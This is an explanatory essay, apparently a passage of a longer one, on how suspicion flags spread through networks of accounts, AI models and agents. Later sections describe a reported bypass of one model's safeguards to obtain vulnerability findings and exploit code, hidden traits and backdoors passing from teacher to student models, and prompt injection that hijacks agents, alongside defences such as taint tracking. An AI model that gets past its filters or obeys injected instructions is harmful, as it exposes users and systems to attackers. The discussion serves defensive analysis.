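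These inputs are invented, but they suggest why analysts seldom made a third hop. A year's work checking numbers at the second hop could be reasonable if it prevented an attack, especially if software could first narrow the list to numbers that share many of the suspect's contacts.

The search can stop at different distances along different branches. A branch should end at a hub, such as a voicemail system or an office network, but it can continue from an account that a reviewer has confirmed as a violator. According to the board, the FBI can work this way by obtaining a suspect's direct contacts and then seeking further individual court orders as new information comes in. This is slower than collecting two hops at once, but a mistaken contact is much less likely to lead to a second round of collection.

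There is a case for leaving such decisions to people instead of writing a number of hops into law. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's 2020 report includes an argument that overly strict statutes limit technological flexibility, and that rigorous oversight may sometimes balance security and privacy better. Obama's cut to two hops, which came before Congress acted, supports this to some extent. But a flexible rule depends on the provider's estimates of precision, and a team that overestimates the precision of its links will follow them too far every time. A fixed maximum in the software, like the NSA's block on a fourth hop, would limit the damage.

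## How to score accounts with many links

The decay formula follows one path to an account, but most accounts have several links, some to trusted accounts, which the provider has investigated and cleared. The provider has to combine the evidence from all these links without counting any of it twice.

### Multiplying the odds

If the links are independent, the provider can convert the base rate to odds and multiply by the likelihood ratio of each link:

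new odds = starting odds × ratio for link 1 × ratio for link 2 × …

Links, like tests, are independent if having one does not make another more likely among violators or among innocent accounts. The table uses the running example, with a base rate of 1% and a link strength of 0.5.

| Known links | Likelihood ratio | Chance of violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1% |
| One to a flagged account (90% precision) | 83 | 45.5% |
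| Two to separately flagged accounts | 83 × 83 | 98.6% |
| One to a flagged account and one to a trusted account | 83 × 0.5 | 29% |

A link to a trusted account only halves the odds that an account is a violator, so it takes six or seven such links to cancel one link to a flagged account. Nearly all accounts are innocent, so even violators often link to them. With these figures, innocent accounts make up 99.5% of an innocent account's links and 49.5% of a violator's.

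The formula greatly overstates the chance of a violation when two links have the same cause. Suppose a couple share a payment card and a laptop, and one partner's account has a flag with 90% precision. Based on the card alone, the other partner has a 45.5% chance of being in violation, and the laptop alone gives the same figure. Multiplying the ratios gives 98.6%. But both links exist because the couple live together, so the laptop adds almost no evidence once the provider knows about the card. Among 1,000 such partners, the provider would expect 14 to be innocent, but about 545 would be.

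Sharing both a card and a device may be slightly stronger evidence than sharing only a card, since a stolen card is then a less likely explanation. The provider can check by treating "card and device" as a single type of link and measuring how strong that evidence is on a sample of accounts. If too few accounts share both, it can count only the strongest link from each cause.

Several paths from one seed can also lead to the same account. In the running example, a two-hop path gives a 23.3% chance of violation. If the provider treats the paths as independent, it calculates a 90.1% chance for two such paths and 99.6% for three. But as with a single path, confidence can't exceed the seed flag's 90% precision.

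### Rules from bitcoin tracing

Researchers have developed several ways to score a whole network at once, and a small example shows how they differ. Account V is a confirmed violator and account T is trusted. V is linked to X, T is linked to Z, and X, Y and Z are all linked to one another. The provider knows nothing else about X, Y and Z.

| Method | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inheritance | 100% | 100% | 100% |
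| Proportional dilution | 33% | 17% | 11% |
| Random walk | 62.5% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Belief propagation | 62% | 50% | 38% |
| Exact answer under belief propagation's assumptions | 60% | 50% | 40% |

Investigators tracing stolen bitcoin use both full inheritance and proportional dilution, which they call "poison" and "haircut". Under full inheritance, if any of the coins going into a payment are stolen, everything that comes out counts as stolen. Applied to accounts, the rule flags X, Y and Z, and even T unless the provider exempts trusted accounts. Loops make no difference, because an account can't be more than fully flagged. Hubs are a serious problem, because one violator on a proxy with 2,000 accounts is enough to flag all of them.

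Under proportional dilution, one stolen coin mixed with three clean ones makes four coins that are each 25% stolen. One way to apply this to accounts is to work outwards from V, giving each account the average score of the accounts it links to and counting those without a score as zero. One of X's three links leads to V, so X scores a third. Under this method, a link to T has the same effect as a link to a stranger.

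Bitcoin payments run forward in time, so stolen coins can't loop back and be counted as a new theft. Account links have no direction, so the provider has to stop after one pass. Dilution protects people on hubs, because one violator among 2,000 links adds almost nothing to their scores. But a violator can also lower their own score by adding harmless links. Dilution also treats suspicion as a fixed amount, like stolen money, when each of a criminal's accomplices is no less guilty if there are 20 of them than if there are two.

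### Random walks and belief propagation

Most research on scoring networks concerns fake accounts on social media, called Sybils. *Interpreting Graph-based Sybil Detection Methods as Low-Pass Filtering* (Furutani, Shibahara and colleagues, 2022) compares the main methods, which use either random walks or belief propagation.

A random walk moves from account to account, following a randomly chosen link at each step. A method called CIA starts its walks at known fakes and gives a high score to accounts they visit often. SybilRank starts its walks at trusted accounts and treats rarely visited accounts as suspicious. SybilWalk uses both known fakes and trusted accounts. Its score is roughly the chance that a walk from an account reaches a known fake before it reaches a trusted account. For X, that chance is 62.5%.

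Loops do little harm to this last score, because each unlabelled account's score is the average of its neighbours' scores and can't exceed the highest of them. Hubs are a bigger problem for methods that count visits. If a walk in the example continued for long enough without restarting, it would spend 30% of its time at X, 30% at Z and only 10% at V. V, the confirmed violator, would tie for the lowest score because it has only one link. SybilRank avoids this by stopping the walk early and dividing each account's score by its number of links.

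Belief propagation is closer to multiplying the odds. For each account, the method sends every neighbour a summary of the evidence received from the other neighbours, so that a neighbour's own evidence doesn't come straight back as apparent confirmation. After many rounds, it combines everything that has reached each account. Trusted labels lower the scores of nearby accounts, just as flags raise them.

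If the network has no loops and the assumptions about the links are correct, the result is exact. With loops, it is an approximation. Suppose unlabelled accounts start at 50%, a common choice in this research, and linked accounts have the same status 75% of the time. If T is removed from the example, the only evidence against X is its link to V, so the correct score is 75%. But the method passes the suspicion from X to Y to Z and back to X, where it counts the same evidence again and raises X's score to 80%.

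Belief propagation multiplies the evidence from every link, so small errors can become large for accounts with many links. If a provider overestimated the likelihood ratio of each link by 0.5%, the errors would multiply the odds for an account with 2,000 links by more than 20,000. One variant, SybilSCAR, limits this by giving links less weight in networks where accounts have many links.

These scores rank accounts by suspicion, but they aren't automatically probabilities. Random walks and belief propagation both give Y a score of 50%, but a provider with a base rate of 1% has no reason to think that half of such accounts are violators. The provider still has to investigate a sample of accounts at each score level to learn what fraction are violators.

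### How far distrust should spread

Trust and suspicion need not spread across the same number of links. Guha, Kumar and colleagues studied this in *Propagation of Trust and Distrust* (2004), using data from Epinions, a review site where users could mark one another as trusted or distrusted. The data contained about 841,000 such ratings, 85% of them positive. The researchers hid 3,250 ratings, one at a time, and tried to predict each from the rest with 81 combinations of methods.

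Researchers compared three ways of handling distrust: ignoring it, letting it spread as freely as trust, and letting it spread only one step. Under the one-step rule, if Ann trusts Bob and Bob distrusts Carl, Ann's view of Carl falls, but Carl's opinions of other people don't affect hers.

The best combination used one-step distrust and got 6.4% of the predictions wrong. With the other settings unchanged, ignoring distrust gave 7.7% errors and spreading it freely gave 7.9%. On a smaller test with equal numbers of trust and distrust ratings, the error rate was 14.7% for one-step distrust and 18.0% for each of the other two methods. Spreading distrust freely did worst, with up to 36.8% errors, when it followed only direct chains and used a simple cut-off to turn scores into predictions. Always guessing "trust" would have given about 15% errors.

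Guha and colleagues explain that distrusting someone's judgement doesn't tell you what to think of the people they distrust. Those people might be even worse, or perfectly reasonable. But in some settings that gave less weight to longer chains, letting distrust spread freely produced fewer errors than the one-step rule, with 7.4% against 9.2% in one case.

For a provider, this modestly supports letting a flag affect only directly linked accounts. The comparison is loose, because Epinions ratings are opinions about people, while a shared card is a fact about two accounts. The study measured only whether one user would approve of another, not whether anyone was guilty.

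### Experiments with wrong starting labels

All these methods need some labelled accounts to start from. In *Graph-based Security and Privacy Analytics via Collective Classification with Joint Weight Learning*, Wang, Jia and Gong (2018) tested what happens when some of those labels are wrong. They used a Twitter network of 42 million users and 1.5 billion "follow" links, counting suspended users as fake and active users as genuine. They gave each method 3,000 labels of each kind, then reversed between 0% and 50% of them, repeating the random choice five times.

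The researchers scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen fake account above a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. Their own method, a form of belief propagation that also learns how much weight to give each link, did best. It scored 0.73 when it ignored the direction of links and 0.78 when it used direction. Direction matters because a fake account can follow anyone. The version without direction tolerated up to 20% wrong labels, and the version with direction lost only a little accuracy at 30%. Methods that started from only fakes or only genuine users were less robust.

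Even with that tolerance, a cut-off that caught 70% of the fakes at a ranking score of 0.78 might also flag about 30% of genuine users. Only about 0.6% of the labelled users were fake, so roughly 99 out of 100 flagged users would be genuine. Wang and colleagues also chose which labels to reverse at random, whereas a real classifier tends to make the same mistake about similar people. They leave deliberate attacks on the labels to future work.

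They got much better results from the top of a ranking. On Sina Weibo, a Chinese social network, they started with 1,980 labelled users and checked 1,000 of the 100,000 users their method ranked most suspicious. They classed 94.9% of those 1,000 as fake. But about a quarter of Weibo users in an earlier random sample were also fake, and the 94.9% includes 8.7% whose accounts had been compromised. An AI provider would want to help the owners of those accounts rather than treat them as violators.

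Furutani and colleagues propose an explanation for why some methods handle wrong labels better than others. They treat the scores as a signal spread over the network. Real groups produce scores that change gradually from one account to the next, while an isolated wrong label produces a sudden jump. A good method keeps the gradual changes and smooths out the jumps. Their analysis predicted that belief propagation would do this well and CIA would do it badly.

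They tested this on four small networks with known groups, treating half the groups as fake. The table gives the ranking scores for SybilBelief, a standard form of belief propagation.

| Network | Members | No wrong labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karate club | 34 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Dolphins | 62 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| American football teams | 115 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
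| Political blogs | 1,224 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The karate club had only six labelled members, so one wrong label could ruin the result. The blogs had more than 200 labels and far more links per member, so correct labels could outweigh wrong ones. The same percentage of wrong labels can therefore be harmless in one network and ruin the result in another.

More recent methods can tolerate more errors if they have a few reliable labels. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Resurrecting Label Propagation for Graphs with Heterophily and Label Noise*, tested their method on Cora, a network of research papers linked by citations. They guaranteed that a tenth of the papers had correct labels and corrupted the other training labels. At a 60% error rate, the method classified 82.5% of the test papers correctly, compared with 46.6% without the guaranteed labels. For a provider, a modest set of carefully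 investigated accounts may be more useful than a large set of doubtful flags.

### When neighbours correct a mistake

These results point to an important exception to error compounding: links can also remove errors. Cheng and colleagues prove this for a simple case. Suppose each label is wrong with probability e, the mistakes are independent, and an account has d neighbours that all truly have the same status as it does. If the provider replaces the account's label with the average of its neighbours' labels, the expected squared error falls from e to about:

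e² + e(1 − e)/d

If 20% of labels are wrong, the error falls from 0.20 to 0.056 with ten neighbours. A majority vote can do better for a yes-or-no decision. With 11 neighbours and the same rate of wrong labels, more than half the labels would be wrong only about 1.2% of the time.

The result depends on both assumptions. If a classifier has mislabelled a whole team of security testers, the vote will repeat the mistake. If many of an account's neighbours have a different status from it, averaging adds new errors.

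Independent evidence about each account also helps. *Label Propagation with Weak Supervision* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2022) derives an upper limit on the average error for accounts at each distance from the labelled ones. The limit rises with that distance and with how often linked accounts have different labels. It falls if the method starts with accurate predictions about the unlabelled accounts. When links and predictions are about equally reliable, the analysis favours relying more on the predictions. A provider could base these predictions on each account's own conduct.

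Many distant accounts taken together can sometimes reveal a status that no single path could. In *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model*, Evans, Kenyon and colleagues (2000) study a tree-shaped network that starts from one item. That item has one of two statuses, each equally likely. Each link passes the status on but reverses it with a fixed probability, independently of the other links. The problem is to work out the original status from the items at the far end.

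Suppose each item leads to b new ones through links of strength λ. At hop n there are bⁿ items. The original status pushes the count away from an even split by an amount proportional to (bλ)ⁿ, while chance alone moves it by about √(bⁿ). The push grows faster than the chance variation if bλ is greater than √b, which is the same as:

bλ² > 1

With 20 contacts per item and a link strength of 0.5, bλ² is 5, so some information about the starting item survives at any distance. With a link strength of 0.2, bλ² is 0.8, and the count becomes useless far from the start. According to *Survey: Information flow on trees*, a simple majority vote works under the same condition as the best possible method, which is that bλ² is greater than 1. *Robust Reconstruction on Trees is Determined by the Second Eigenvalue* (2004) shows that this condition still determines whether information about the starting item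 survives when the labels at the far end are very noisy.

This is consistent with the rapid loss of confidence along a single path. One seed flag is weak evidence about any particular account three hops away, but labels on all 8,000 accounts at that distance could together be strong evidence about the seed account. A provider could use those labels to check a doubtful seed if it obtained them without relying on the seed.

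The condition guarantees only that some information survives, which may allow an estimate barely better than a guess. It assumes a network without loops, but real accounts share contacts. It also assumes that both statuses are equally common, but violations are rare. *The Kesten-Stigum Reconstruction Bound Is Tight for Roughly Symmetric Binary Channels* extends the result to nearly balanced cases, but a base rate of 1% is far from balanced. Mossel and Peres note in *Information flow on trees* that in some other cases the exact pattern of labels remains informative below the threshold, even though their count does not.

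### Microsoft's TITAN

*Web Scale Graph Mining for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes one of these systems in commercial use, Microsoft's TITAN. It scores items such as network addresses, files and emails for a security platform that hundreds of thousands of organisations use. TITAN links the items through the security alerts they appear in and updates the network every hour.

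Each item starts with a score between 0 (harmless) and 1 (malicious), and unknown items start at 0.5. TITAN then repeatedly replaces each item's score with a weighted average of its neighbours' scores, a method called label propagation. Microsoft also considered belief propagation, but label propagation was more than five times as fast on its network. Links lose weight with age, and a link between a network address and an alert lasts at most 12 hours.

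In TITAN, items that start at 0.9 or above, or at 0.1 or below, keep their original scores. This stops correct labels from fading, but it also prevents neighbours from correcting a wrong one. If a harmless address starts at 0.95, a thousand harmless neighbours won't lower its score, and it will keep raising theirs. TITAN also uses a form of full inheritance, because each incident starts with the highest score of any alert in it.

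Freitas and Gharib checked the scores in 12 regions. They used 70% of the known labels for propagation and 10% to adjust the scores so that analysts could read them as probabilities. On the remaining 20%, TITAN had an average F1 score of 0.89, with regional averages from 0.82 to 0.95. The F1 score combines precision and detection and has a maximum of 1. Based on customer feedback and experts' examination of thousands of incidents, they also report 99% precision when the platform used TITAN to stop attacks automatically.

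The expert reviews are the stronger evidence, but the 99% applies only to attacks that the platform acted on, not to the millions of items that TITAN rates as high-risk each week. The test on known labels is weaker than it looks, partly because of where the labels came from. Some came from experts and customers, but others were scores that Microsoft had calculated from facts such as how many organisations and security products had flagged an item, so the test partly measured whether TITAN agreed with another automated score. Splitting the labels at random could also put emails from the same attack in both the starting set and the test set, which would make the test easier than recognising a new attack.

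### When flags become training labels

TITAN's own conclusions could also become evidence for its later scores. Its scores help the platform decide which attacks to stop. When the platform stops one automatically, the alert gets a starting score of 1, which TITAN then holds fixed. A mistaken score could therefore trigger an action that makes the mistake look like an established fact an hour later. Freitas and Gharib describe no step that keeps such alerts out of the starting labels, though they don't report any harm from this.

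A provider that adds its association flags to its list of known violators creates the same loop. Suppose the running example has a base rate of 1% and a link strength of 0.5, and the provider starts with 1,000 seed flags at 90% precision. In each round, it doubles the list by flagging linked accounts and adding them.

| Round | Accounts on the list | Share really in violation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 90% |
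| 1 | 2,000 | 68% |
| 2 | 4,000 | 51% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 39% |

The provider's own figures would show no decline. If it tested its flags against the list, every flag would appear correct, because flagging an account puts it on the list. Any link strength it measured from the list would be inflated for the same reason.

Missed violators cause the opposite error when a provider treats every unflagged account as innocent, as the Twitter experiment did with active users, because the provider then trains the system on those violators as examples of good behaviour. To avoid both errors, the provider has to train and test only on accounts whose own conduct it has investigated, including some picked at random from those the system never flagged.

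## When a flag should pass between AI models and agents

A payment card shared between users is only evidence that they might be working together, and doesn't cause any of them to break the rules. A link between AI models can also transmit faults, because a copy of a model has the faults of the original. Whether a flag should pass from one model to another therefore depends on what the fault is and whether that kind of link can transmit it.

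### Links between models

A model's *weights* are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds. Two services that run identical weights have the same abilities and built-in faults, but they can still behave differently because companies usually add their own instructions, filters and limits on who may use the service. If a model recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, other copies will probably do the same, but other websites that use the model may be fine if the problem is that one company forgot to switch on its filter.

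Other links between models give less reason to pass on a flag. In *fine-tuning*, a developer trains an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. In *merging*, a developer combines the weights of several models, for instance by averaging them.

| Link | What can pass | What need not pass |
|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | Abilities and built-in faults | A failure of one service's filters |
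| Fine-tuning | Most of the parent's abilities and habits | Anything the extra training changed |
| Merging | Some traits of each parent | Any particular trait |
| Distillation | Whatever the teacher's answers display | The teacher's filters, and faults its answers never reveal |
| Shared training data | Errors and biases in that data | Faults from other stages of training |
| Shared developer | Mistakes in the developer's methods | A fault specific to one model |

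A flag on a model should therefore name the fault and where it lies. If the record contains only the word "unsafe", nobody can tell which related models to worry about.

Good test results can pass along the same links as flags. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users, and found little. Because the two share an underlying model, it concluded that Fable 5 would be similar. That inference is reasonable for tendencies that come from the weights, but it would not have worked for resistance to hackers, because Anthropic gave the two models different filters.

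### Traits hidden in training data

Distillation is harder to judge because a student model can pick up a trait that nobody can see in the teacher's answers. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats it with variations.

The researchers first instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They throw away any answer that contains anything except numbers. They train a student on about 10,000 of the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction about cats, then ask it about its favourite animal in 50 ways, 100 times each. The trained students sometimes name cats far more often than before, although they have seen only numbers.

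In the original experiments, the effect appeared in several OpenAI models and in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. In Qwen2.5-7B, it appeared for only four of the animals tested: cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

Later studies disagree about how easily the effect occurs. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Nief and colleagues found no transfer when they trained all the weights instead, and concluded that the effect was a by-product of LoRA. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found that full training could also pass on the trait, but that it took far more data. With about 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favored cats, a student model with the smallest possible add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3%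 for a student whose weights were all trainable.

A company that checks a student model for a hidden trait can miss it if the test uses the wrong instruction. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the teacher model had a preference for wolves, and every training example began with an instruction telling the student that it was ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when given that same instruction, but in only 0.9% when told that it was Qwen.

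### When teacher and student have different origins

Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed only if teacher and student came from the same base model, meaning the model before fine-tuning. Their theoretical explanation is that if two models start with the same weights, training one to imitate the other's answers, on any subject, tends to move its weights in the same direction as the other's.

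Several later experiments support them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for three animals passed between Qwen and OLMo, an open model from a different family. Qwen students trained on OLMo's numbers named cats 1.2% of the time, dogs 5.2% and tigers 2.6%, all below their rates before training. When OLMo students were trained on Qwen's numbers, the rate for dogs rose only from 11.9% to 13.2%, the rate for cats barely changed, and the rate for tigers fell.

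*Beyond Owls* (2026) found that an ability also passed between copies of one model but not to a model from a different family. A Qwen model that had been taught to count letters in words did so correctly 97.6% of the time. Another copy got better at counting letters after training on the first one's answers to unrelated questions. Nemotron, a model from a different family, scored 9.5% after the same treatment, against 9.3% for a control, although it could reach 80.9% when taught directly. The study also found that a model can inherit backdoors from its teacher. These are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and they are a much more serious reason for a flag than a fondness for owls.

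Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, looked more closely at what the two models need to share. They used versions of Pythia, a small research model, that differed in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. They counted how many students came to favour the teacher's animal more than any control student did.

| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
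|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model family (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A common origin makes a very large difference, but it is not strictly necessary. One student that shared neither starting weights nor data order with its teacher still gained 61 points.

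Traits can also cross between model families when the training data is ordinary text. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment called phantom transfer, in which a teacher model that favors, say, the United Kingdom answers everyday questions. A filter and an AI judge remove every answer that appears to refer to the preference. Models from other families trained on the remaining answers still pick it up, but later researchers found that people and AI judges could often spot faint traces of it in those answers. The preference therefore seems to spread through traces the filtering missed rather than through a hidden signal.

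So if a teacher model has a hidden fault, its developer has good reason to test student models built from the same base model, even if their training data looks clean. Students built from a different base are a lower priority. These probably include the models that the Chinese laboratories trained on Claude's answers, if the laboratories started from their own base models. Those models could still learn anything that Claude's answers openly showed.

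None of this justifies flagging a student without testing it. Most of these experiments deliberately gave the teacher a strong preference, and many students didn't acquire it.

### Finding a model's parent

A company needs to know how a model was made to follow any of these links, and developers don't always disclose this. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a way to infer it from the model's behaviour. A fine-tuned model's outputs usually stay close to its parent's. If a model resembles a candidate parent much more than it resembles unrelated models, the candidate is probably its real parent.

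As with accounts, most matches can be false when a test looks for something rare. If 1% of the models on a website derive from a model with a known backdoor, a test that finds 90% of them needs a false positive rate of about 0.1% for 90% of its matches to be correct.

Testing one model against many possible parents creates a similar problem. If none of 50 candidates is the real parent and each has a 1% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is 39%, assuming the errors are independent. Choosing the closest candidate without requiring a minimum similarity would be worse, because it would always produce a match, even when the real parent isn't among the candidates.

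Two models can also resemble each other when neither was derived from the other. They may have learned from the same public text or from the same teacher model's answers. A backdoor in a model's weights would pass much more readily to a fine-tuned copy than to a model that had only imitated some of the original's answers, so the website could flag the wrong models if it confused the two relationships.

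A false match is particularly harmful if the model already has descendants. Suppose the website wrongly lists a popular model as derived from the one with the backdoor, and other developers have openly built 200 models on the popular one. All 200 would inherit the flag, even though the records of their own origins were accurate.

The website can check each model for the fault instead of relying on parentage alone. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies inherited traits from the changes that fine-tuning made to a student's weights, without using the training data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that found and blocked such traits without harming the student's performance on its intended task. These methods need access to the student's weights or training process, which an outside customer may not have.

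### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government acted against two models after a complaint about one of them. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June with the same weights but different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its filters sent requests about subjects such as hacking to a weaker model. Mythos 5 lacked the cybersecurity filters, but only a small group of approved organisations could use it.

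The complaint was about Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with the Treasury secretary on 11 June. Fortune (2026) reported that he also expressed concern about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including other companies'.

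The next day, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The letter doesn't fully explain why it covered both models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter names both and relies on a rule about military intelligence use in countries such as Russia and China, but doesn't identify the uses that worried the department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

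David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave a fuller explanation the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said the bypass defeated the safeguards that separated the public model from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. If the danger was what the weights could do, it made sense to consider both models together.

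The bypass of Fable 5's filters revealed nothing new about Mythos 5. Anthropic had already announced that Mythos 5 was exceptionally good at hacking, and approved customers could use that ability without a bypass. The model's main safeguard was the restriction on who could use it, and Amazon's report did not challenge that restriction. A flag for "users can get past the filters" should have applied only to Fable 5.

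The government may have had a separate reason to restrict Mythos 5. Tom's Hardware also cited a Semafor report that the White House suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned this when they discussed the bypass. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) later reported concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close ties to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. If this concern influenced the order, part of the case against Mythos 5 was a flag by association, based on a customer's connections.

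Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress had already asked for the technical evaluations and asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability.

Anthropic found in its tests that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask. The government had thus acted on the link between two models with the same weights but taken no action against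 others that, Anthropic's tests suggest, could do the same thing.

This is strong evidence that the reported results were not unique to Fable 5, but it doesn't rule out that a better version of the bypass would have found something more dangerous. An official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that other models were not national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. A gap in the filters does matter more if the model behind them is more capable.

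The government eventually treated the two models separately. On 26 June it allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5 but kept Fable 5 restricted. Mythos 5 could return first, despite having fewer filters, because the government could approve its users one organisation at a time. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), government testers had rejected earlier changes as inadequate. The new filter also blocked more harmless programming requests, so ordinary users were still affected.

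### Agents that meet a flagged agent

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools such as email, a web browser or a payment account. An attacker can hijack an agent through *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in a web page, message or file that the agent will read. The hijacked agent may then pass those instructions to other agents, so an agent can be hijacked through contact with another.

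A flag should pass from one agent to another only if the first could have sent the second harmful text. Suppose an agent exchanged messages with 40 others during a week, and an attacker hijacked it on Thursday. Twelve of the others received messages from it after that, and three of those 12 could spend money or send files. An investigator should check those three first, then the other nine. There is no reason to flag the remaining 28, which either had no contact with the agent after it was hijacked or only sent messages to it.

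Agents can also be linked by a common operator, the person or business that runs them. If the operator told one agent to steal passwords, the operator's other agents deserve suspicion too. If an outsider hijacked the agent, the operator is a victim. The other agents may have the same weakness, especially if they use the same instructions and tools, but it may not have been exploited. The record should distinguish agents that may be vulnerable, which need repair, from agents that have been hijacked, which need investigation.

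The link is even weaker between two agents that only run on the same model, because a popular model may run millions of agents that have nothing else in common. A flag on one agent would justify testing the others for a weakness in the model, but not treating them as hijacked.

### Marking data that came from outside

An agent's developer can track everything that outside text might have influenced, rather than wait for the agent to misbehave. This is called *information-flow tracking*, or taint tracking. The software labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and updates the labels as the agent works. It can then, for example, stop the agent from sending a file because of an instruction in a stranger's email.

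*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a system called FIDES. In its basic version, the agent starts with a trusted label. If the agent reads anything labeled untrusted, the software changes the agent's label to untrusted, and everything the agent writes or does after that carries the untrusted label.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email and then book a meeting room. One of the emails is a newsletter from outside the company. The booking has nothing to do with the newsletter, but it gets the same untrusted label because it comes afterwards.

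The basic rule is cautious because a model mixes everything it has read, which makes it hard to prove that the newsletter had no effect on the booking. If the original labels are right and the software misses no inputs, any result without the untrusted label is free of influence from untrusted sources. The FIDES paper acknowledges that the rule may be too conservative.

The untrusted label also spreads fast, and before long nearly everything has it. If 2% of the items an agent might read are untrusted and it reads 100 of them in a day, there is an 87% chance that at least one is untrusted (1 − 0.98^100). If the agent then saves notes that it reads every morning, it will start each later day with the label.

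As with full inheritance in a network of accounts, the label carries almost no information. Suppose attackers influence 1% of sessions and the label appears on 87% of all sessions, including every one the attackers influenced. The chance that an attacker influenced a given labelled session is then only 1.15%. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that it can make agents unusable unless developers find safe, automatic ways to remove labels.

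### Keeping the labels useful

The simplest remedy is to keep untrusted text away from the part of the agent that makes decisions. The dual-LLM pattern, an early design, gives tools to a model that never sees untrusted data and has a second model, without tools, read that data. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes CaMeL as separating an agent's plan from the outside data that the plan handles. FIDES can also hide data in a named container, which the agent can pass along without reading, and reveal it only when necessary.

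With this arrangement, an agent could forward the newsletter to a colleague while its own label stayed trusted. But if the user asked it to do whatever an email requested, the agent would have to read the email to choose its next step, and its label would then have to change.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a design that allows more kinds of work than the dual-LLM pattern, where the model that reads untrusted data can't use any tools. The main agent sends a helper to read the untrusted material, and only the helper's label changes. The helper can still use tools, under tighter restrictions once it has read the material. It returns its answer in a labelled container, which the main agent can pass on without opening.

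The FIDES paper describes another method, from Siddiqui and colleagues, that tries to label only the results that untrusted text influenced. It identifies which messages affected a response, then generates the response again from those messages alone. In the meeting room example, the second attempt would use the user's request and the calendar but not the newsletter, so the booking could keep its trusted label. The regenerated responses were about as useful as those produced from all the messages, but the method takes more computing because the model has to answer again.

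*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information each result carries from each source. This would let weak influences fade, much as the decay formula does for accounts. But an attacker may need very little influence. If a fraudulent email changes only the bank account number in a long payment request, the money goes to the thief even though nearly all of the request still comes from trusted sources.

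A person can also approve exceptions. If an agent attempts 100 sensitive actions in a day and 87 carry the untrusted label, its user will get 87 approval requests and may soon stop reading them. If better tracking cuts the number to ten, the user has a reasonable chance of noticing a strange one. Each approval can be wrong, and it removes a warning from everything that follows.

Narrower labels are more likely to miss a real influence. An agent may paraphrase an attacker's text, store it in memory for a later session, or change a decision because of it without copying a word. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system that looks for all these routes. In 400 test scenarios based on 20 real agent frameworks, NeuroTaint was substantially better than FIDES at detecting when data from a risky source had reached a sensitive action. Cai and Wen describe the overhead as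 modest. But NeuroTaint works offline, so it is better suited to tracing an attacker's text afterwards than to stopping a payment in progress.

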